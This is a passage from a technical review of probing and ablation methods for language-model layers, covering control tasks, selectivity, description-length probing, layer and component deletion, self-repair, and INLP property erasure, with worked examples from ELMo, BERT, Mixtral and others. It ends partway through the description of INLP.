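Each word must keep the same random tag wherever it appears. If each token had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on new tokens. Researchers can also assign the tags by another shortcut they suspect, instead of by word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives random labels to positions because its hidden states come from different positions in a model's written reasoning.

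Hewitt and Liang compared the two LSTM layers of ELMo, using English newspaper text with 45 tags. They also tested an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's embeddings. With linear probes, the accuracies in percent were:

| Input to the probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

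Layer 1 leads by 0.6 points on real tags but by 6 points on random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small lead on real tags may come from clearer word identity rather than a better representation of parts of speech.

Selectivity puts layer 2 ahead, but that ranking depends on subtracting accuracies. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) instead uses the proportion by which the error shrinks:

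$$\mathrm{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

That study applies the formula to numerical predictions, but it also works for accuracy. ELMo's layer 1 has an error of 2.8 percent on the real tags and 28.8 percent on random tags, and layer 2 has 3.4 and 34.8 percent, so both layers have an error reduction of 0.90. Layer 1 has higher accuracy on the real tags, while layer 2 has higher selectivity. It is safer to report the accuracy on random tags separately than to combine it with the real-tag accuracy in a single score.

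*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. But selectivity also rises when a layer loses word identity, as the comparison of ELMo's layers shows. Low selectivity doesn't necessarily mean the property is missing, either. Li and Subramani found values near zero for base forms even in early layers, where probes recover them very accurately. A probe can find a word's base form largely by looking up the word, so it can learn random labels about as easily.

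*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection to Hewitt and Liang's method, which assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Hidden states also contribute to that success because they contain word identity. A probe that worked by prompting the model scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although a different test had suggested the opposite.

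This objection matters less for an input ablation, because the goal is to compare what the hidden states contribute. Suppose the prefix beats the suffix by 6 points on real tags and by 20 on random ones. Then the early layers identify words more clearly, which may explain the 6-point gap. If the prefix and suffix tie on random tags, that explanation is much less likely.

### The same three points at 0.95 and at 0.60

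Suppose removing some layers lowers accuracy from 0.95 to 0.92 for one property, and from 0.60 to 0.57 for another. For the first property, using the word alone gives an accuracy of 0.92, and the best available system reaches 0.97. For the second, harder property, using the word alone gives 0.30, and the best system reaches 0.90.

| | From 0.95 to 0.92 | From 0.60 to 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the word alone, before removal | 0.03 | 0.30 |
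| Gain over the word alone, after removal | 0 | 0.27 |
| Share of the possible gain, before and after | 60%, then 0% | 50%, then 45% |
| Increase in the number of errors | 60% | 7.5% |

The first drop removes the probe's entire gain over the word alone, while the second removes a tenth of the gain. This difference comes from the word-alone scores, not from the low starting score. If the word alone gave 0.57 for the second property, the second drop would also remove the entire gain.

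Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a general measure. The floor $F$ is the score achievable from some simple input that the researcher names, and the ceiling $C$ is the score achievable from everything the model received. The difference between them is the headroom. If a probe on hidden states scores $A$, the share of the headroom it recovers is

$$U = \frac{A - F}{C - F}$$

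Garg tested the measure on small transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, the models have to infer how much the studies' true effects differ. Garg probed for a quantity that depends on this inference and scored the probes by $R^2$, the proportion of variation they explain. When the data changed so that chance error within each study dominated, $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. It fell because the data had become less informative, not because the hidden states had become worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, but the probe recovered a similar share of the headroom, 78 percent before the change and 82 percent after it. Conditional probing without this correction would have been misleading, because the gain over the baseline roughly halved.

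Garg also calculated floors for published probes of language models. One linear probe predicted the colour of each square on an Othello board from a model trained on lists of moves, with an accuracy of 0.74. A program that used only who had placed each disc and ignored later flips scored 0.80, so the probe's accuracy was not evidence that the model encoded the state of the board. The model did encode it, because a linear probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81 when researchers labelled the squares as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

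In an input ablation, the prefix and suffix share the same floor and ceiling, so

$$U_{\text{prefix}} - U_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{A_{\text{prefix}} - A_{\text{suffix}}}{C - F}$$

Dividing by the headroom changes the size of the gap but not its direction, so it can't reverse a conclusion about one model. It may, however, change which of several models or categories seems to depend most on early layers.

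The right floor depends on the question. Antoine and colleagues' full paths all score below the 0.91 floor set by the word alone, but far above the 0.18 floor set by a constant guess. Garg recommends naming the floor before looking at the probe's scores. When no single floor is obviously right, Garg recommends reporting several, starting with the simplest input. Ceilings also need care, because underestimating the ceiling makes $U$ too high.

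### Smaller inputs and smaller probes

Removing layers also shrinks the probe. Without Mixtral's first eight layers, a routing path has 48 numbers instead of 64, and a classifier with 100 hidden units loses 1,600 of its 8,015 parameters. Shrinking the probe can inflate the drops from removing early and late layers, but not the gap between them.

Researchers can test how much of a drop is due to the layers' position by removing the same number of layers from elsewhere. Mixtral's 32 layers contain 25 blocks of eight consecutive layers, including the first eight and the last eight. Suppose removing the first eight lowers the probe's score by five points and removing the last eight lowers it by two. If removing a block in between also lowers it by about two points, the early layers are unusually important. If it lowers it by about five, the early layers are ordinary and the last eight are unusually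 dispensable. Antoine and colleagues state that removing the first layers hurts more than removing the last, which is compatible with both cases.

Removing eight layers at random is a less exact comparison, because most of the removed layers still have neighbours in the input that may hold similar information. It will therefore often cause a smaller drop than removing eight adjacent layers. It is still useful for estimating how much the size of the input matters by itself.

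Probe capacity can also change the comparison between layers. On ELMo's layer 1, Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 percent on real tags and 92.8 on random ones. With only 10 hidden units, it scored 97.2 and 80.6, so the extra units mainly helped it memorise. Dropout, which switches off random inputs or units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably reduce memorisation. A gap between prefix and suffix that appears only with the largest probe may come from memorisation, though it could also reflect information that a small probe can't decode.

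### Counting the bits needed to send the tags

Researchers can count the effort of learning in each probe's score instead of choosing a probe size in advance. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice has a text's hidden states and tags, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If both had a trained probe that gave the correct tag a probability $p$, sending that tag would take $-\log_2 p$ bits. But Bob has no trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to provide one.

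In the online version, Alice sends a first block of $n_1$ tags without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible tags. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end of the data. If $B_i$ is the $i$-th of $S$ blocks, the description length is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_i} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{i-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

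where $q_{i-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on the first $i-1$ blocks gives to the correct tag $y_j$ when it receives the hidden state $x_j$. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short total. Voita and Titov also used a variational version, which charges directly for the information in the probe's weights, and it ranked the layers in the same order. With Hewitt and Liang's data and a larger multilayer probe, the online version gave these results for ELMo:

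| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

The probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones when it reads the embedding, because the word fully determines its random tag. But learning the random tags takes far more bits. Layers 1 and 2 differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy but by 20 percent in description length. Layer 1 also needs fewer bits for the random tags, so its advantage on real tags may still come from clearer word identity. Controls for memorisation are therefore still necessary when using description length.

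Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that large probing datasets need this method. They point out that, with enough data, the complexity penalty for a simple probe with $m$ parameters and $n$ training examples is approximately $\frac{m}{2}\log n$. This penalty is the same for any two signals of equal size, so they can differ only in how well the probe predicts from them. In their comparison, ordinary accuracy clearly distinguished trained from random networks once they had removed the memorisable items.

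Their argument applies to a prefix and suffix of equal size if the dataset is large enough, but not to a full input and a shortened one, which have different values of $m$. The approximation is also unsafe for Mixtral's routing paths, where Antoine and colleagues' classifier had only about ten training tokens per parameter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses description length. This measure can even improve when redundant layers are removed from the input, because the probe has less to learn.

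### Training again or masking

A researcher could avoid training dozens of probes by training one on all the layers and setting some of its inputs to zero at test time. This is called masking, and it answers a different question. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, did it both ways. They trained linear probes on hidden states from LSTM translation systems and language models, and ranked the individual numbers in those states (the neurons) by the weights that the probe gave them. They then kept only the top or bottom 10 percent. For English POS tags and a translation system, the accuracies in percent were:

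| Neurons kept | Others masked, same probe | New probe trained |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Top 10 percent | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 10 percent | 15.8 | 80.6 |

Keeping only the top neurons lowered the score by 23.7 points with masking but by 4.4 points with a new probe. Keeping only the bottom neurons lowered it by 77.7 points with masking and 12.9 with a new probe. The masked probe's results alone would suggest that the bottom neurons contain almost no information about parts of speech.

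Masking inflates drops because the probe's weights were learned with every input present. Suppose two inputs are identical, each equal to 1 for nouns and 0 for other words. A probe might add them and predict "noun" if the sum exceeds 1, halfway between 0 and 2. With one input masked, the sum never exceeds 1, so the probe never predicts "noun", even though the remaining input identifies every noun. A new probe trained on the remaining input would lower the threshold to 0.5.

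Masking measures how much an already trained probe relies on certain inputs. Only retraining gives evidence about where the information is, because it measures how well a probe can do without those inputs. Researchers fit new probes after erasing a property for the same reason. Antoine and colleagues trained new classifiers, so their drops do not depend on what an earlier probe relied on.

In Dalvi and colleagues' baseline, choosing each word's most common tag gave 91.6 percent accuracy. Using all the neurons scored only 1.9 points higher, and using the top 10 percent scored lower even after retraining.

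### Random seeds and uncertainty

The random seed that sets a probe's starting weights can change the result of a close comparison. In Voita and Titov's experiment, ELMo's layer 1 scored higher than layer 2 with one seed (97.48 to 97.31 percent) and lower with another (97.38 to 97.48 percent). Description length separated the two layers clearly with all five seeds. Kunz and Kuhlmann averaged each result over ten seeds.

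The choice of test tokens adds uncertainty, which is smaller for the gap between prefix and suffix than the two separate accuracies might suggest, since both probes face the same tokens. Let $b$ be the proportion of the $n$ test tokens that only the prefix probe gets right, and $c$ the proportion that only the suffix probe gets right. The gap is $b - c$, and its standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

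For the invented accuracies of 0.84 and 0.78, $b$ and $c$ could range from 0.06 and 0 to 0.22 and 0.16. With 38,800 test tokens, the standard error is between 0.12 and 0.31 percentage points, which is small compared with the six-point gap.

The formula assumes that tokens are independent, but tokens in the same sentence share a context and a topic. Resampling whole sentences from the test set with replacement, and recalculating the gap each time, gives a more realistic range. That range still applies only to text of the same kind. Belinkov notes that researchers have hardly studied how the size and composition of the probing dataset affect results, so testing on a second corpus would be more useful than measuring the gap more precisely on the first.

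### A protocol for comparing early and late layers

The following procedure combines these controls. Mixtral's routing paths serve as the example, but the steps are the same for hidden states.

1. **Fix the comparison in advance.** Choose the property, the signal, two kinds of probe (linear and small multilayer) and the numbers of layers to remove, such as 8 and 16 of 32. Decide how large a gap would matter. For routing paths, give each expert its own yes-or-no input, so that the arbitrary numbering has no effect.
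2. **Split the data twice.** Make one split by whole documents and another by word form. In the first test set, mark the tokens that have their word's usual tag, those that have another tag, and those whose word never occurred in training.
3. **Measure the floors and the ceiling.** Useful floors are the most common tag overall, the most common tag of each word, and a probe on the same model with random weights. A tagger trained for the task gives an estimate of the ceiling.
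4. **Train new probes on equal inputs.** For each number of layers removed, train one probe without the first layers, one without the last and one without a block from the middle. Train another on all the layers. Tune each probe on data outside the test set.
5. **Repeat with random tags for words.** Use the same inputs and the same probe designs.
6. **Repeat with the word supplied.** Give each probe the token's embedding alongside its other input.
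7. **Vary the seed and resample the sentences.** With ten seeds, steps 4 and 5 take 7 inputs × 2 sets of labels × 2 kinds of probe × 10 seeds = 280 small classifiers per data split.
8. **Report the full score, both drops and the gap.** Give them in accuracy and in bits, separately for each group of tokens from step 2. If the prefix leads on ordinary tokens but loses its lead on unusual tags and when both probes have the word, the early layers' advantage is mostly word identity. If the lead survives both tests, early layers offer the probe more about the word's use in its sentence.

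## Removing layers, tokens or components from the running model

The probes described so far read the activations of models that ran normally. Other researchers delete part of a model, run the rest and measure how much worse it performs. They often find that early layers matter most, which resembles Antoine and colleagues' result. But deletion measures how much the rest of the model depends on a layer, and a model can depend heavily on a layer that holds no particular information about grammar.

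### Why early damage spreads

Suppose a researcher deletes layer $k$ of a model with $n$ layers. Let $f_j$ be the update that layer $j$ adds to the residual stream, which depends on the hidden states that the layer receives, including those of other tokens. Write $\tilde h$ for the hidden states of the damaged model. The final state changes by

$$\tilde h^{(n)} - h^{(n)} = -f_k\big(h^{(k-1)}\big) + \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} \Big[ f_j\big(\tilde h^{(j-1)}\big) - f_j\big(h^{(j-1)}\big) \Big]$$

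The term before the sum is the loss of layer $k$'s own contribution. The sum is the change in what later layers add because their input is different. In GPT-2 Small, the sum has eleven terms if the researcher deletes layer 1 and none if they delete layer 12. Each altered update becomes part of the next layer's input. These terms can worsen the damage or offset some of it.

Suppose layer 1 of a model does no grammatical work and only shifts every vector into the range that later layers learned to handle. Without it, those layers would fail and tagging accuracy would fall sharply, even though a probe could read no more about tags after layer 1 than before it. Conversely, deleting a layer where a probe reads tags very accurately may not hurt the model's performance, because neighbouring layers supply the same information or because the model's predictions never use it.

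Removing early layers from the running model usually harms its performance a lot, because every later layer was trained on their output, whereas a probe usually loses little accuracy when early hidden states are removed from its input. Both results can occur in the same model. In a mixture-of-experts model such as dbrx-base, deleting the first layers would also change the input to every later router, and would therefore change the later expert choices that Antoine and colleagues used as input to their classifiers.

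### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped them with a neighbour in models from five families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3.2, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without further training, the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy in predicting the next token, measured on a million tokens of text. That range evidently leaves out the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The last layers were also sensitive, while the middle layers tolerated both changes well.

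Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Both layers still run after a swap, though each receives input that it never had in training, so unfamiliar input alone seems to do limited damage in the middle of a model. At the first layer, even a swap ruined the predictions. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, and think that without it the rest of the network is "thrown off distribution". (They also describe it as a function of the current token only. That can't be literally true, since attention already runs there.)

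In the same study, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer to detect whether a word such as *bank* has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. Yet removing a single middle layer harmed the model least, so a layer's probe accuracy does not show how much the model depends on that layer. Neighbouring middle layers have similar hidden states, so when one is removed, the next still receives nearly the same input.

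The earlier paper *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found an even sharper contrast. Only deleting the first layer had much effect, while deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Image-recognition networks with residual connections had shown the same pattern in 2016, but similar networks without them had not tolerated deletion. This suggests that the tolerance comes from the residual stream and has little to do with language.

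How much a layer matters also depends on the task. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Without the earliest layers, the models could not produce coherent text. Removing particular later layers, mainly layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama, reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 60 to 80 percent. On trivia questions, the largest drops were only 10 to 30 percent.

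Part of this contrast may come from the length of the answers. A damaged model that gets each step of a solution right 95 percent of the time completes 20 steps without error only 36 percent of the time, but its accuracy on single tokens would hardly show the damage. Length can't be the whole explanation, because errors would accumulate after the loss of any layer, and Nepal and colleagues found that a few layers stood out. These were the same layers in versions of each model that had received different kinds of further training.

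### How the remaining layers compensate

When researchers delete a component, later components sometimes change what they add in ways that partly compensate for it, an effect called self-repair. The drop in performance then understates what the deleted component normally contributed.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers partly undo each other's work even in an undamaged model. In five of seven model families, each layer's update tended to point against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. To test whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one, the researchers scaled the earlier update by different amounts before the later layer received it. Doubling the update made the later layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it made the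 later layer push in the direction of the missing update, most strongly in early layers. Patrawala and colleagues caution that such extreme changes put the model in states that never occur in normal use, and that the push toward a missing update may come from a separate mechanism.

A small calculation shows how this affects a deletion experiment. Suppose layer $k$ adds a vector $a$, and the next layer responds to it by adding $\mu a$. What remains in the residual stream is

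$$a + \mu a = (1 + \mu)\, a$$

If $\mu$ is −0.3, deleting layer $k$ removes only 70 percent of $a$ from the next layer's output. If $\mu$ is −1, the next layer cancels everything that layer $k$ wrote in that direction, so deleting layer $k$ makes no difference after that point. Patrawala and colleagues estimated these responses for small changes. For the strongest directions in the earlier update, they found many values near −1 and others near +0.5, so the next layer cancels some parts of a layer's update and reinforces others. These estimates may not hold for a change as large as deleting a whole layer.

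"Self-repair" suggests that the model detects damage and reacts to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on. They gave four language models statements to judge as true or false, in pairs that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons (single units of the feed-forward networks) accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons by a dose $\lambda$. The value +1 is the neuron's normal state, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, a straight line fitted the contribution well:

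$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ was negative in 52 of the 68 units. Suppose such a unit has $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$. In the normal model it contributes −2, which counts against the right answer. When $\lambda$ falls to 0, it contributes +1. Someone who only compared the model before and after the intervention would think that the unit had started to compensate for it, although the unit followed the same rule throughout.

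This account also shows that setting a component to zero doesn't simply remove its information. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one, so the neutral value is 2. Zero lies beyond the value for "false", at a dose of −2, so setting the neuron to zero pushes the model strongly towards the wrong answer. Ahmad and colleagues found that zeroing the core neurons gave different pairs of statements very different doses. Their evidence covers one task in those four models and a second task in GPT-2 Small. It concerns single units, so it may not explain what happens when a whole layer is removed.

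Later layers may not be able to compensate for the loss of an early layer. *Is One Layer Enough?* examines models for tabular data, in which performance often fell immediately after a skipped layer and recovered in the layers that followed. In the TabPFN models, it typically did not recover when the skipped layer was an early one. Skipping an early layer leaves more layers to repair the damage, but all of them also receive damaged input.

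### Removing a third of the components

A larger deletion comes closer to the way researchers remove blocks of layers from a probe's input. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied Falcon-H1-0.5B, a small model with 36 layers. Each layer has ordinary attention and, in parallel, a state-space component, which processes the text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. They set the output of the state-space components to zero in the first, middle or last 12 layers, leaving attention and the feed-forward networks in place. In a separate set of runs, they did the same to attention. These were the scores:

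| Components removed | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC-Challenge (science) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | GSM8K (arithmetic problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.568 | 0.736 | 0.512 | 0.400 |
| State-space, first third | 0.255 | 0.294 | 0.274 | 0.020 |
| State-space, middle third | 0.454 | 0.592 | 0.457 | 0.280 |
| State-space, last third | 0.538 | 0.676 | 0.485 | 0.160 |
| Attention, first third | 0.278 | 0.244 | 0.442 | 0.040 |
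| Attention, last third | 0.553 | 0.659 | 0.492 | 0.260 |

Removing the early state-space components lowered the model's MMLU score by 31 points, while removing the late ones lowered it by 3. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The model kept only 2 percent of its margin over guessing without the early components, compared with 91 percent without the late ones. Removing the early components also reduced ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag scores to near chance, and the model solved almost no arithmetic problems. One would expect failure on every kind of task if the later layers could no longer process their input. It provides no evidence that the early components hold general knowledge or any other particular kind of information.

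Removing early attention lowered MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores to about chance, but the HellaSwag score kept nearly three quarters of its margin over chance. A general breakdown would have lowered HellaSwag more. The late state-space components also matter for some tasks. Removing them lowered the arithmetic score from 0.40 to 0.16, although the lower score is based on only 50 problems.

One important layer can dominate such results. Borobia and colleagues ran five trials on another model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing six randomly chosen layers in each. Perplexity rose from 7.6 to 204,370 in the trial that removed the first layer, and to an average of 350 in the other four. A comparison between the early third and the late third of a model may therefore mostly reflect whether the first layer is missing. Also removing a block that starts at layer 2 would show how much the other early layers matter.

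Borobia and colleagues note that they did not retrain the damaged models, so they measured how much the existing model depends on a component rather than how well a model could do without it. Deleting layers from a running model is therefore like masking a probe's inputs without retraining the probe, except that the part left without retraining is nearly the whole network.

### A control for general damage

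To show that a component matters for grammar in particular, researchers need to compare its removal with another intervention that does equal harm overall. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison. A neuron in a feed-forward network computes a weighted sum of its input, called the pre-activation, and passes it through an activation function. In older networks this function turned every negative sum into zero, but in most recent language models it lets small negative values through. Kong and colleagues investigated whether the models use these values.

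Kong and colleagues chose the 1 percent of neurons in each layer whose sums were distributed least like a bell curve. These neurons tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. They set these neurons' negative sums to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. As a control, they did the same to many more neurons whose sums were distributed most like a bell curve, adding neurons until perplexity had risen by the same amount. In Llama 3.1 8B, this took about 40 percent of the neurons in each layer. Another control used a random 1 percent.

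They tested grammar with TSE, a collection of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one, and random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Model | Unmodified | Chosen 1 percent | Control with equal perplexity | Random 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
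| Qwen3 8B Base | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

In Llama and Mistral, removing the chosen neurons reduced grammar accuracy almost to chance, while the control didn't reduce it. The control did more harm on eight benchmarks that don't test grammar. In Llama, it increased errors by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for the chosen neurons. General damage can't explain both results, because the control increased perplexity as much without reducing grammar accuracy. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, and on BLiMP, a broader grammar test, Llama's accuracy fell only from 81.2 to 77.5 percent.

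Kong and colleagues then divided Llama's 32 layers into eight groups of four and repeated the intervention on one group at a time. Intervening on the early groups harmed grammar most, and errors accumulated as they added more groups. This fits the idea that early layers process grammar. But Kong and colleagues matched perplexity only for the intervention on the whole model, not for each group, and damage to the first four layers passes through the 28 that follow. A control that raised perplexity as much as the intervention did in each group would show whether early layers matter more for grammar than for everything else.

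### Zeroing token vectors in BERT

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) makes the most direct claim about parts of speech. Its experiments removed the vectors of selected tokens rather than layers or neurons. Penn had co-written the 2022 paper that questioned whether BERT processes language in the order of a classical pipeline. The new study argues for a similar order without relying on probes.

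For each token in a text, they compute the cosine similarity between its hidden state and every token's hidden state at the same layer, then fit a straight line that predicts the hidden states' lengths from those similarities. They call the token a repelling magnet if hidden states that point in a similar direction to its own tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. The magnet's strength is $R^2$, the share of the variation in length that the line explains. In the early layers of BERT and four other models, the repelling magnets were mostly punctuation and function words such as *the* and *was*.

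To test whether the magnets matter, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of BERT to tag parts of speech and another to classify the sentiment of a text as positive or negative. At one layer at a time, they replaced the vector of every strong magnet ($R^2$ above 0.5) with zeros. They removed repelling magnets in layers 1 to 3 and attracting magnets in layers 10 to 12. For comparison, they zeroed an equal number of random tokens. The accuracies were:

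| Layer | POS, random tokens | POS, magnets | Sentiment, random tokens | Sentiment, magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.068 | 0.779 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.785 | 0.113 | 0.838 | 0.808 |
| 3 | 0.858 | 0.427 | 0.896 | 0.818 |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.917 | 0.851 |
| 11 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.910 | 0.763 |
| 12 | 0.929 | 0.902 | 0.904 | 0.696 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers are crucial for syntax and late ones for meaning, but several features of the study's design make this contrast hard to interpret.

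The reported accuracy of the unmodified models is 91.5 percent for POS tags and 94.9 percent for sentiment, but these figures appear to be swapped. POS accuracy at layers 10 and 11 is exactly 94.9 percent in both conditions. If the unmodified tagger had scored 91.5, removing tokens would have improved it by 3.4 points, whichever tokens were removed. Sentiment accuracy with random tokens starts at 91.7 percent in layer 10 and drifts down, which is consistent with an unmodified score of 91.5. The error doesn't affect the comparison with random tokens, but it changes the size of every drop from the unmodified model.

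The tasks are also scored differently. In POS tagging, BERT has to label every word, including those whose vectors Liu and colleagues have erased. If they zero *the* at layer 1, the model can infer its tag only from the surrounding words. A sentiment classifier gives one label to the whole text and can usually do without *the*. So removing function words would hurt POS tagging more than sentiment classification even if early layers did nothing special for syntax.

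Still, the erased words can't account for most of the fall to 0.068. If the unmodified accuracy was 0.949, accuracy fell by 88 percentage points. If only erased words were affected, Liu and colleagues must have erased at least 88 percent of all words. But they erased equally many in the random condition, and BERT still tagged 74 percent of the words correctly, which it could hardly have done from the remaining 12 percent. Zeroing the magnets at layer 1 must therefore have ruined the tags of many words whose own vectors were intact. An accuracy of 0.068 is probably worse than always guessing the same common tag would achieve, which suggests that the model broke down rather than lost a single kind of information.

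Sentiment accuracy also fell at layer 1. Guessing between two labels gives an accuracy of about 0.5, so the unmodified accuracy of 0.915 was only 41 points above guessing. The classifier lost 30 of those points, or nearly three quarters. The results for layer 2 are better evidence of a real difference between the tasks. With magnets removed at that layer, sentiment accuracy was only three points below the random condition, while POS accuracy was 67 points below it.

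Liu and colleagues do not report how many tokens they erased, which makes these rows hard to compare. The two fine-tuned models have different hidden states and so may have different magnets, and in a very short sentence many tokens could pass the $R^2$ threshold by chance. The number of erased tokens matters most at layers 10 and 11, where POS accuracy is 0.9490 in all four results. The simplest explanation is that the POS model had few or no strong attracting magnets in those layers, so Liu and colleagues erased almost nothing. If so, the results don't show that POS tagging can do without late magnets.

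The late sentiment results have another possible explanation. BERT adds a marker at the start of every text, and a sentiment classifier built on BERT normally reads only that marker's final vector. Liu and colleagues count special tokens such as this marker as possible magnets. If they used the normal classifier and zeroed the vectors that leave layer 12, erasing an adjective such as *stunning* could not have changed the prediction, because no later layer would pass the change on to the marker. Only erasing the marker could lower accuracy, and erasing it in about half of the texts would be enough to reduce accuracy from 0.915 to 0.696. Randomly chosen tokens would seldom include the marker, which would explain why erasing them left accuracy at 0.904. The drop would then reflect the loss of the classifier's only input and would not show how the late layers handle meaning.

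A few changes to the experiment would settle most of these doubts. Liu and colleagues could leave special tokens alone, report how many tokens they erased, and score POS tags only on words whose vectors they did not change. They could also erase an equal number of function words that are not magnets as a comparison, and replace each vector with an average one instead of zeros, so that later layers receive something closer to their normal input. If POS accuracy on the unchanged words still collapsed but sentiment accuracy did not, that would be good evidence that BERT's tagging depends on the early vectors of these tokens.

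## Erasing the property and training the probe again

Erasure removes one property from the hidden states while every layer still runs. This comes closer to removing the information itself than deleting layers or tokens does. But the erasure may be incomplete, and researchers can only find out by training a new probe on the edited states.

### Deleting one direction

Researchers often try to erase a property from the hidden states by projecting out only the direction that one linear probe uses. They take a large drop in the model's performance as evidence that the model needs the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions depend on the edit having removed the property, which Jiang (2026) tested in *Refit the Probe*.

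Jiang trained small models on three synthetic tasks, including Parity and Dyck. In Parity, the model reads zeros and ones and outputs at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In Dyck, it reads brackets and outputs how deeply they are nested. On layer 1 of a transformer trained on Dyck, a linear probe recovered the depth with an accuracy of 1.000, and after Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a new probe also scored 1.000. In a Mamba trained on Parity, a model with state-space components instead of attention, the layer 4 scores were 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Yet on Dyck, the same deletion reduced the models' own accuracy by close to a third.

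Jiang explains this with a hidden state of two numbers that both equal the label, $h = (y, y)$. Suppose the probe uses only the first number. Deleting that number's direction leaves $h' = (0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second number. The model also fails if its later layers use only the first number, but it is unaffected if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs $y$, because $y$ was still available after the deletion.

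A trained probe would normally spread its weight over two perfect copies of a property, so deleting its direction would remove both. If the copies are noisy, the deletion can leave some of the information behind. Suppose each copy is a number equal to 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1 in the first copy and 4 in the second. If nouns and verbs are equally common, the best linear probe gives the first copy four times as much weight as the second and gets 87 percent right. After the deletion, nouns and verbs still differ along the remaining direction, and a new probe gets about 65 percent right.

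### Repeating until no linear probe succeeds

The obvious remedy is to delete that direction as well. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, made the repetition into a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property. Its weights form a matrix $W$ with one row per tag.
2. Project every hidden state onto the nullspace of $W$, which is the set of vectors $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. If $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, the edited state is $h' = (I - W^{+}W)\,h$. The old probe now gives every token the same scores.
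3. Train a new probe on the edited states and project again.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common tag.

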